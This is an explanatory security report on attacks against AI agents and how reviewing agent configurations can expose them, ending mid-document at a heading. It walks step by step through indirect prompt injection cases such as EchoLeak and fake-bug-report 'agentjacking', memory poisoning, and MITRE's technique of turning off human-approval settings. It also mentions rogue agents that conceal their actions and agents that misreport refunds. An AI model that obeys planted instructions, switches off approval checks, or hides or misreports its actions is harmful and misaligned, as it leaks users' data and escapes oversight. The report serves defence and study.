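# Attacks on AI agents and how configuration review can detect them

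## What an agent's configuration contains and how attacks on agents are classified

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps toward a task by calling tools, which are functions such as sending email, querying a database or running a command. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search internal documents and operate business systems. To do this work, agents hold credentials, meaning the keys and passwords of the people or organizations they act for. An attacker who can steer an agent does not need to break into those systems, because the agent already has access. The agent may leak data, run code or change records because it treats the attacker's text as part of its task.

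How much harm an attack can do depends largely on the agent's configuration, which is set before the agent starts. The configuration is everything outside the model that determines which instructions the agent receives, what it can access and what it may do without asking. Configuration review means inspecting these settings, by hand or with a program, for any that an attack could use. Such a setting is called an exposure, even if no one has ever used it in an attack.

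### How an agent works

US government guidance from October 2026 gives a definition that separates the model from the software around it. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an agent system typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and further software to coordinate them. ("Super intelligence" here is just the US government's current term for AI. It does not mean a stronger kind of system.)

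The division matters because the model itself only reads text and produces text. The scaffolding does everything else. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the morning's support emails and open a ticket for each one. The work then runs in a loop:

1. The scaffolding assembles one long text from the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and passes it to the model.
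2. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it names the mail tool and asks for messages since six o'clock.
3. The scaffolding checks the call against the agent's permissions. Depending on what it finds, it runs the tool with a stored credential, asks the user first, or refuses.
4. The scaffolding adds the result, in this case the emails themselves, to the end of the text and passes the whole thing back to the model.
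5. The model chooses the next call, perhaps to the ticket tool, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

After the fourth step, emails from strangers sit in the same text as the instructions from the user and the developer, with no hard boundary between them. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The third step, by contrast, is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so it blocks a forbidden call no matter how convincing the text that led the model to request it. Configuration supplies some of the text the model reads at the start and the rules the scaffolding applies to each call.

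### The parts of a configuration

*AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques from the American research nonprofit MITRE, sorts the files that attackers look for into system prompts, tool configuration, skills and workflows, and deployment settings. A reviewer needs somewhat finer categories, because a single file often holds several things with different functions.

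The system prompt is the text a developer or employer places before every conversation. It sets the agent's role, its standing rules and often the internal logic of the service. The model can fail to follow these instructions. For example, a rule against emailing customer data outside the company will usually work, but removing the email tool always prevents the agent from emailing it.

Instruction files do a similar job for a single project. A coding agent reads a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start and treats it as guidance on how to build the software, which tests to run and what style to follow. The security difference is that the file sits in the project's repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change what the agent reads. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project also gets any instruction files the stranger put in it.

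A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of job, such as filling in tax forms or producing slides in a company's house style. Because a skill can include code, a reviewer has to read it both as instructions and as software.

Hooks are code that the scaffolding runs at set moments, such as when a session starts or just before each tool call. They take effect regardless of the model's choices, so a team might use one to block any write to a folder of payroll records. An attacker can also use a hook to run malicious code without having to deceive the model.

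An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A server's declaration gives the scaffolding either a network address to connect to or a program to start on the user's own machine. The declaration therefore determines which outside parties supply the agent's tools. Those parties also supply each tool's description, which goes straight into the text the model reads. MITRE lists mcp.json and claude_desktop_config.json among the usual files for these declarations. A declaration may fix the server to one exact version, which is called pinning, or accept whatever version is newest at the time.

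Permissions determine which calls go ahead, which wait for a person's approval, and which fail. Reviewers should be most interested in preapproval, which lets an agent perform a class of actions without asking each time. A preapproval can cover anything from a single command that runs the project's tests to every command the machine can execute, and either would look like one short line in a file.

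An agent's credentials, such as keys, tokens and database connection strings, determine whose authority it acts with. The agent needs them to do useful work, and MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* explains that people often store them in configuration files for convenience, rather than in more secure places such as secret managers or encrypted vaults. An attacker who finds a working key in such a file can access the database or cloud account directly, without going through the agent.

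Sharing settings control who may use the agent and who may see or edit it. If an employee builds an agent that runs with the employee's own credentials and then opens it to the whole company, every colleague can use that employee's access through the agent. Related settings control what can start the agent. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent part of its catalog, calls these activation triggers and gives incoming emails, incoming messages and newly added documents as examples. If an agent starts whenever an email arrives, anyone who knows the address can send it input.

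### Review, testing and monitoring

Configuration review happens before anything goes wrong, and much of it consists of static checks, which inspect files without running the agent. Testing is a separate practice that runs the agent on prepared tasks, some containing hostile content, and records what it does. Monitoring, also separate, tracks the calls of an agent that people are already using.

If the email agent's owner has preapproved the tool that sends mail, a reviewer can establish from the files alone that the agent reads messages from strangers and can send messages without asking for approval. The reviewer can't tell from the files how often the model would obey a planted instruction. A tester can estimate that by placing a hostile email in the inbox for a few hundred runs and counting how often the model obeys it, but the estimate applies only to the model and emails tested, and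 the rate may differ for a new version of either. Someone watching the logs sees only what actually happens, such as a message going to an unknown address, perhaps in time to stop a second one.

Another practice, enforcing rules while the agent runs, now has a proposed standard. In September 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security community, announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP (2026) describes the standard as extending its existing guidance on agents toward practical enforcement at runtime. The rules enforced at runtime are also settings, so a configuration reviewer has to read them too.

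### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Anyone who reviews more than a handful of agents will use a scanner, a program that reads the files and raises alerts. Reviewers measure a scanner's quality with three numbers, which they calculate by sorting its verdicts into four groups. True positives (TP) are real problems it flags, and false negatives (FN) are real problems it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items it leaves alone.

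Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner finds, precision is the share of its alerts that are real problems, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. It flags 40 of the malicious skills and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so its recall is 80% (40/50) and its false positive rate is 10% (95/950). But only 40 of its 135 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 30%, and whoever reviews the alerts will spend most of their time on harmless skills.

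Precision also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 500 of the 1,000 skills in a collection are malicious, the same scanner, with the same recall and false positive rate, catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 50 benign skills, so its precision rises to 89%. A developer who tests a scanner on an evenly balanced collection will therefore report a higher precision than users will see on a marketplace where malicious skills are rare.

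Precision, recall and the false positive rate also require different data. Researchers can estimate precision by checking only the alerts. To measure recall, they must also know which problems the scanner missed, which in practice requires a collection already labeled by other means. The false positive rate requires a count of harmless items. These are easy to count when each item is a whole skill, but almost impossible to count when an item is any line of code that might have triggered an alert and did not. For this reason, studies of code scanners often report only precision.

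Whether a scanner is right to flag something also depends on what counts as a problem. A broad preapproval in a file is an exposure even if its owner meant no harm and no attacker ever finds it, so flagging it is correct when checking for exposures but a false positive when checking only for malice.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

Two public classifications supply most of the vocabulary for what a reviewer should look for in an agent's configuration files. The first is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which follows the format of OWASP's well-known list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agent list, and an expert board with members from NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies reviewed it. The list is meant to help people who build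 and run agents decide which failures to guard against first.

The risks are coded ASI01 to ASI10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published when the list came out in December 2025, briefly describes each risk and gives a known case for six of them.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions put the attacker's goal in place of the user's | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
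| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to destructive effect | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent picks up while running | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language reaches a path that ends in running code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
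| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes the agent's behavior long after the first contact | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages between agents misdirect a whole group | |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal passes down an automated pipeline and does more damage at each stage | |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | |
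| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or pursues aims of its own | An agent on the coding platform Replit |

The entries can overlap. Tool misuse, the harmful use of a tool that the agent is permitted to call, often follows a goal hijack, so one incident can belong under both codes. Some entries are also easier than others to detect in a configuration file. Excess privileges, unvetted servers and open paths to code execution all leave traces in settings, but a rogue agent may have a faultless configuration.

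OWASP keeps a separate, older list for language model applications in general. It issued a new edition of that list in September 2026, but the announcement included no new edition of the agent list. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. Runaway resource use, misinformation and exposure of hidden context come next. The last two are weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which such applications store text for searching) and unsafe handling of model output.

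Excessive agency is the entry closest to configuration review. It covers systems that have more functions, permissions or freedom to act than their task needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose from sixth place to third. The basis for the ranking also changed, with OWASP's contributors testing their judgment against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, said in the announcement that expert judgment and incident records matched most clearly on excessive agency. His company sells protection for agents, so he has an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with the rise in rank.

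Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but the incident record gives that ranking less support, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Practitioners could be overrating the threat. The records could also be undercounting it, since an attack that begins with a planted instruction and ends with stolen data may well be recorded as a data leak.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the MITRE catalog that is the source of the entries on configuration files and credentials, describes the same events from the attacker's point of view. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations for systems that use AI. A tactic is something the attacker wants at a given stage, such as access or stolen data, and a technique is a way of getting it. Security teams use the catalog to describe incidents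 in common terms and to rehearse attacks on their own systems. The first rehearsal scenarios from MITRE's project covered prompt injection against company chatbots.

The catalog first covered agents in version 5.0.0, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) dates to September 2025. That version held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Zenity counts 14 of the techniques and sub-techniques as the first about agents. The version also renamed an existing technique, the compromise of a language model's plugin, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

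The same version introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. A reviewer with many exposures and limited time can use the grades to decide what to fix first.

Several entries concern configuration, and together they describe a plausible attack. An intruder may begin with files that the owner has left in public. MITRE added this technique after the first batch, and says the files show what an agent can do, which services it reaches and sometimes which keys it uses. If nothing is public, the intruder may look for the same information on the victim's system, through a dashboard or the files themselves, which MITRE calls *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. Asking the agent "What tools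 do you have access to?" can be enough without the files, so keeping a configuration secret is weak protection. The intruder may then take credentials from the configuration and use them elsewhere.

The intruder may also change the configuration, not just read it. According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, this is useful to an attacker because the change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the file. An attacker might rewrite the system prompt, replace a knowledge source or redirect a tool to a malicious service. The entry also covers turning off the setting that makes an agent wait for human approval, which makes the attacker's later steps easier. Attackers have altered configurations in real incidents.

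ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Cunningham and Dotter report that by April 2026, one phase of MITRE's work with companies had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies. Not all of these concern agents. MITRE now issues updates monthly, so any count of techniques needs a date.

### Where the two classifications meet

OWASP lists what can go wrong for an agent's owner, while MITRE lists what an attacker does. Many entries in the two lists correspond, and OWASP's 2026 list for language models adds references to MITRE's ATLAS and to OWASP's own agent list. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches a store of documents before it answers. MITRE's term "RAG credential harvesting" means using the AI to find passwords that somebody left in those documents. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an attacker compromises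 a harmless tool that the agent already uses, for example by changing its description or hiding new logic inside it.

| OWASP risk | Closest ATLAS techniques | Where a reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection | Triggers, and tools that bring in outside content |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Permissions, above all preapprovals |
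| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting | Credentials and sharing settings |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | MCP server declarations and skills |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Settings for memory and long-running threads |

The pairs are approximate. For instance, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both instructions that an attacker gets the model to save to memory and instructions that appear earlier in the same conversation, so it partly overlaps with goal hijack.

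Two OWASP risks, cascading failures and rogue agents, can occur without an adversary, so they don't fit naturally in ATLAS, which catalogs adversary techniques. OWASP has no separate risk for someone reading or rewriting an agent's configuration, although doing so can lead to almost any of its ten risks, depending on what the attacker finds or changes. For configuration review, ATLAS is therefore the better guide to protecting the files, and the OWASP list is better for judging the harm a bad setting might cause.

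### NIST's planned controls for agents

Neither classification imposes requirements. In the United States, detailed security requirements usually come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalog of controls for information systems. The catalog includes controls on least privilege and a family of controls on managing configurations, but NIST wrote them for systems in general. An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how they apply.

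NIST proposed a set of control overlays for AI in August 2025. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five parts: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and controls for developers. Configuration settings are among the components that the overlays may address. Only the predictive AI overlay has a published outline, from January 2026. As of the project's latest update, on October 20, 2026, the two agent overlays were still plans. That update mainly changed the project's name, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

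NIST's work on terminology is further along. On November 9, 2026, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the latest in a series that predates agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). Comments are open until December 18. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, so its terms may well appear in the agent overlays. For now, an organization that wants a federal control set written for agents has to adapt the general catalog itself.

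## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the results of its tools as a single text. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. Anyone who can write part of the text has a chance to direct the agent, and for many agents that includes anyone who can send an email or publish a web page.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from content

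Ordinary software tries to keep code and data apart. If a customer types a database command into the name field of a web form, a well-built program stores it as an odd name and doesn't run it. Many classic attacks exploit programs that fail to keep the two apart. Perplexity, a company that runs AI search and agent products, replied to a NIST request for information with *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes language models as the latest and perhaps most severe case of the same problem. With a model, a sentence in an email can affect the next tool call in the same way as a sentence from the user.

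The application labels each passage with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and developers train the model to give some roles priority over others, an arrangement known as an instruction hierarchy. But the model receives the labels and passages as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Li and colleagues point out that nothing in the model's architecture stops a low-priority passage from influencing the output. The model usually follows the hierarchy, but only because it was trained on examples.

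Other tendencies work against the hierarchy. Models give more weight to recent text, and training for helpfulness teaches them to comply with the latest request. In an agent's loop, the latest text is often a tool result, which may well include content written by a stranger.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. A customer might try to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing its system prompt or granting a discount. In an indirect injection, the instructions come from someone else's content, and the user does nothing wrong.

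Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, planted text sabotaged the results of a search assistant. In another, the instruction was in an image, so a filter that checks only text would have missed it.

An attacker who injects instructions directly usually starts with an ordinary user's access to the service, while one who injects them indirectly uses the victim's access, which may include a mailbox, a company's files or a developer's machine. Indirect injections can arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool results, or in text that is part of the agent's own setup, such as a poisoned tool description or a planted instruction file.

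The indirect form also seems harder for models to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio of about 75 to 1 is only a rough comparison.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches the mail and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could use Copilot to extract that material by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack as follows:

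1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence and carries no malware, so the company's mail system delivers it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. The instructions in the email lead Copilot to pick out sensitive details and write them into a web address in its answer.
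4. The program that displays the answer contacts that address automatically, as it would to load a picture, and the attacker's server records the details.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything, although the employee does have to use Copilot. Copilot's answer doesn't mention the email, so the employee has little reason to suspect it.

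Microsoft had placed three safeguards along this path: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the program could load content. The attack got past all three. Even with them in place, Copilot still read strangers' mail together with confidential files and could trigger outside connections.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It published the details on June 11 and reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. Only researchers are known to have run it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while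 the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores are based on an attack that needs neither an account nor any action by the user.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. These settings are the part of the repair most relevant to a configuration reviewer. The drawback is that an assistant that ignores outside mail can't find the quote a supplier sent last week.

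*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product that EchoLeak affected. Microsoft fixed this earlier flaw in July 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to fetch sensitive content from the inbox and put it into a link, but the user had to click the link. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with a Gmail connection. The data left from the agent's servers, not from the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that an employer monitoring its own browsers and machines might therefore see nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

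### Agentjacking

Instructions can also be hidden in text that isn't a message to a person, such as an error report. Sentry collects error reports from running applications so developers can see what has broken. An application in a visitor's browser needs a key to submit a report, so Sentry makes these keys public by design. Anyone who finds one can submit a false report.

In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* demonstrated an attack on coding agents that read bug reports through Sentry's MCP server. When a developer asks the agent to fix the outstanding errors, it mistakes the attacker's text in a fake report for repair guidance and runs the attacker's code. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that the code ran with the developer's own privileges. Agents ran it even after being told to ignore untrusted data, so a written rule can't be relied on to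 prevent the attack.

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that an attacker could have used. The figure measures exposure, not actual attacks. In controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on the false reports. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives an 85% success rate across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet sells security for agents, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as large. Still, Sentry added a content filter in response to the report, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. A complete fix is harder because developers connect the service so that the agent will act on what the reports contain.

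The attack is possible because one setting connects the agent to the reports and another lets it run commands on the developer's machine. If the agent had to ask before running an unfamiliar command, the developer would at least have a chance to refuse.

### Memory and messages between agents

EchoLeak and agentjacking take effect while the planted text is in the model's context, but memory can make the effect last. Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts about a project, and the scaffolding loads these notes into later conversations. If a planted email leads an agent to save a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent may use that account weeks later. By then someone may have deleted the email, and the note looks like something the agent learned during normal work. Li and colleagues observe that wrong facts can also enter memory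 through error and affect later decisions. In either case, a correction has to include the stored notes.

Instructions can spread between agents in a similar way. For example, a research agent that can only read the web might write a summary into a shared workspace, where a payment agent with no web access reads it. If a web page has steered the research agent, the attacker's text can reach the payment agent through that summary.

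Li and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", a long-standing problem in computer security in which a program with high privileges acts for someone who lacks them. Each agent may stay within its own permissions while the group does something no user asked for. Reconstructing who authorized what is also hard, since the decision may have passed through several agents, files and retries. For a reviewer, an agent's untrusted sources therefore include everything its partner agents read.

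### How often attacks succeed

The largest public measurements come from competitions that award prizes for hijacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) describes an early one, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents and more than 60,000 succeeded.

A later competition focused on indirect injection. The testing company Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to put text, such as the body of an email. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent take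 a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

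Even when few attempts succeed, the risk can be considerable if attackers keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who finds a text that works can send it to thousands of inboxes.

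The attacker also doesn't need to know which model a company uses. The 44 attacks in the researchers' sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The correlation between a model's general ability and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. The model's family and training seemed to matter more.

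Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that most real attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Developers have since released successors to the 13 models, and Gray Swan has kept running the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds through August 2026 and a new three-week contest against agents in their production software. For newer models, the main published rates come from system cards, the reports developers publish with a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. VentureBeat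 gives figures from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Agents tested | Test conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, late 2025 | People attacking by hand, with knowledge of the conversation and the target action | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, coding | Up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
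| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, operating a screen | No added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Three GPT-5.6 models, August 2026 | OpenAI's own indirect tests | 2.9% to 3.8% on average | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's selected attacks, no safeguards specific to injection | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Anthropic |
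| Popular coding agents, June 2026 | False error reports in controlled tests | 85% | Muncaster |

The number of attempts explains much of the spread. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula fits Fable 5.1 well. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, so p is about 0.07%, and the formula gives 1.0% for 15 attempts, which matches the reported figure. It doesn't fit Opus 4.6 on a screen. With p at 17.8%, success within 200 attempts would be practically certain, but the reported figure is 78.6%. This is probably because nearly every attack failed on some tasks, while on others an attack succeeded within a few attempts, so the average rate isn't accurate for either group.

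Success rates also depend on which attacks are tested. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September card puts the rate for the same model at 4.8%. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported set in between, which probably accounts for most of the change. The 85% rate for agentjacking doesn't contradict the low rates for coding agents elsewhere, because Tenet tested one finished attack on a task where the agent was supposed to act on the report, while the competition counted every failed draft as an attempt.

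Models have clearly improved. On the September test, the best model from another developer reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%, so Fable 5.1's 1.0% is a large improvement. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Most of these tests use known attacks or a fixed set of tasks, whereas an earlier CAISI post recommends adapting attacks to each new system and making repeated attempts at each task.

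None of these figures measures how often attackers succeed against agents in everyday use. Measuring that would require counting the hostile texts that agents read without effect, and those leave little trace.

### The layers of defence

Developers and owners can act at four points: the model's training, the incoming text, the environment where the agent runs, and the outgoing actions.

Training comes first because every other layer benefits from it. Researchers have taught models the instruction hierarchy with examples and have also tried to build it deeper into the model. In one approach that Li and colleagues describe, each token carries a learned signal of its source, so the model doesn't have to infer the source from markers in the text. The falling rates in the system cards suggest that developers' work on resistance is helping, but it doesn't guarantee protection. An owner who switches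 to a cheaper model may lose much of that protection without changing any other setting.

Filters try to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. Hostile text is rare, which lowers a filter's precision just as it does a skill scanner's. If 20 of 100,000 documents contain an attack, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 18 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the agent discards everything the filter flags, it will lose about 1,000 legitimate documents. If a person checks every flagged document instead, the agent saves less work. Filters also slow down every step of a long task.

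Even so, filters help. Safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 when it was using a screen from 78.6% to 57.1% after 200 attempts. In the default permission mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic now pairs a check on incoming tool results with a second classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. An attack has to get past both, but both make statistical judgments that can be wrong.

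Isolation accepts that some attacks will get through and limits what they can affect. The simplest form is a sandbox, a closed environment with few files and connections. A more ambitious design, called CaMeL, divides the work between two models. Say a user asks an agent to move a meeting to the date in a colleague's email:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan: read the email, extract the date, update the calendar.
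2. The second model reads the email and returns the date.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks which values came from untrusted text.

An instruction in the email to forward some files has no effect because the plan contains no such step, but the email can still supply a wrong date. The design also requires knowing the legitimate steps in advance, which Li and colleagues regard as an open problem for agents that take on new and complex requests.

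The last layer is a set of fixed rules that the scaffolding applies to each call: lists of allowed tools, limits on the number of payments or deletions, checks on a tool's inputs, and a requirement that a person confirm certain actions. Li and colleagues consider these rules the most mature of the defences and argue that every agent should have at least one such layer for actions with serious consequences. However, people who see too many confirmation requests begin to approve them without reading, so requiring confirmation for every action can protect less than requiring it only for payments and deletions.

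Fixed rules also can't evaluate content. An agent allowed to email customers can send them something false without breaking any rule. Li and colleagues therefore recommend combining all the layers, using filters to reduce the number of attacks, training to make the remaining attacks less likely to succeed, and isolation and rules to limit the damage.

### What the configuration reveals in advance

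A reviewer can use the configuration to list an agent's untrusted sources before any attack. The reviewer needs to know who can write to each source.

| Source | Who can write to it | Where it appears in the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Mail tool; triggers that start the agent |
| Web pages | Anyone who publishes a page or posts a comment | Search and browsing tools |
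| Error tracker or ticket system | Often anyone who uses the product | MCP server declarations |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, and sometimes outside partners | File connections and sharing settings |
| Memory | Indirectly, anyone whose text an earlier session read | Memory settings |
| Other agents | Indirectly, anyone whose text those agents read | Shared workspaces and links between agents |

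Compiling the list requires some knowledge of the services involved. A declaration for Sentry's server shows that the agent reads error reports, but not that strangers can submit them. Once a reviewer knows the sources, the same files show what the agent could do after reading a hostile text and which of those actions need approval. The most serious case is an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out, as Copilot could in EchoLeak.

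The configuration can't show whether a particular text will succeed, because that depends on the model, the wording, the task in progress and partly on chance. Even the model named in the settings may not be the one that answers. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's other safety classifiers passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks about equally well, failing in one of 1,653 runs, compared with four of 5,471 for Fable 5.1.

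## Tool misuse and the settings that make it possible

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a shop gives its customer service agent a tool that can refund up to $500 on any order. The shop wants to refund only goods that arrive damaged, but neither the tool nor the scaffolding enforces that policy. If a customer persuades the agent to refund an undamaged coat that cost less than $500, the agent makes the payment through a permitted tool with a valid credential, and the log shows an ordinary refund.

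The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes tool misuse as coercing an agent into using tools outside its policy boundaries. This becomes possible wherever the permissions enforced by the software are wider than the policy the owner wants. Suppose a shop's agent can issue any refund up to $500, but the owner wants refunds only for damaged goods. The shop could narrow the gap by lowering the limit, or by making the tool refuse any refund without a damage report on file.

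Tests for tool misuse have to cover the agent's tool calls as well as its replies, because an agent may report a refund it never issued or decline a request after already issuing the refund. The Cloud Security Alliance evaluated PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems with hostile requests. PyRIT can send requests in bulk and score the answers, but it doesn't observe tool calls by itself. The Alliance therefore advises testers to record the calls separately and compare them with the model's replies.

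### The confused deputy

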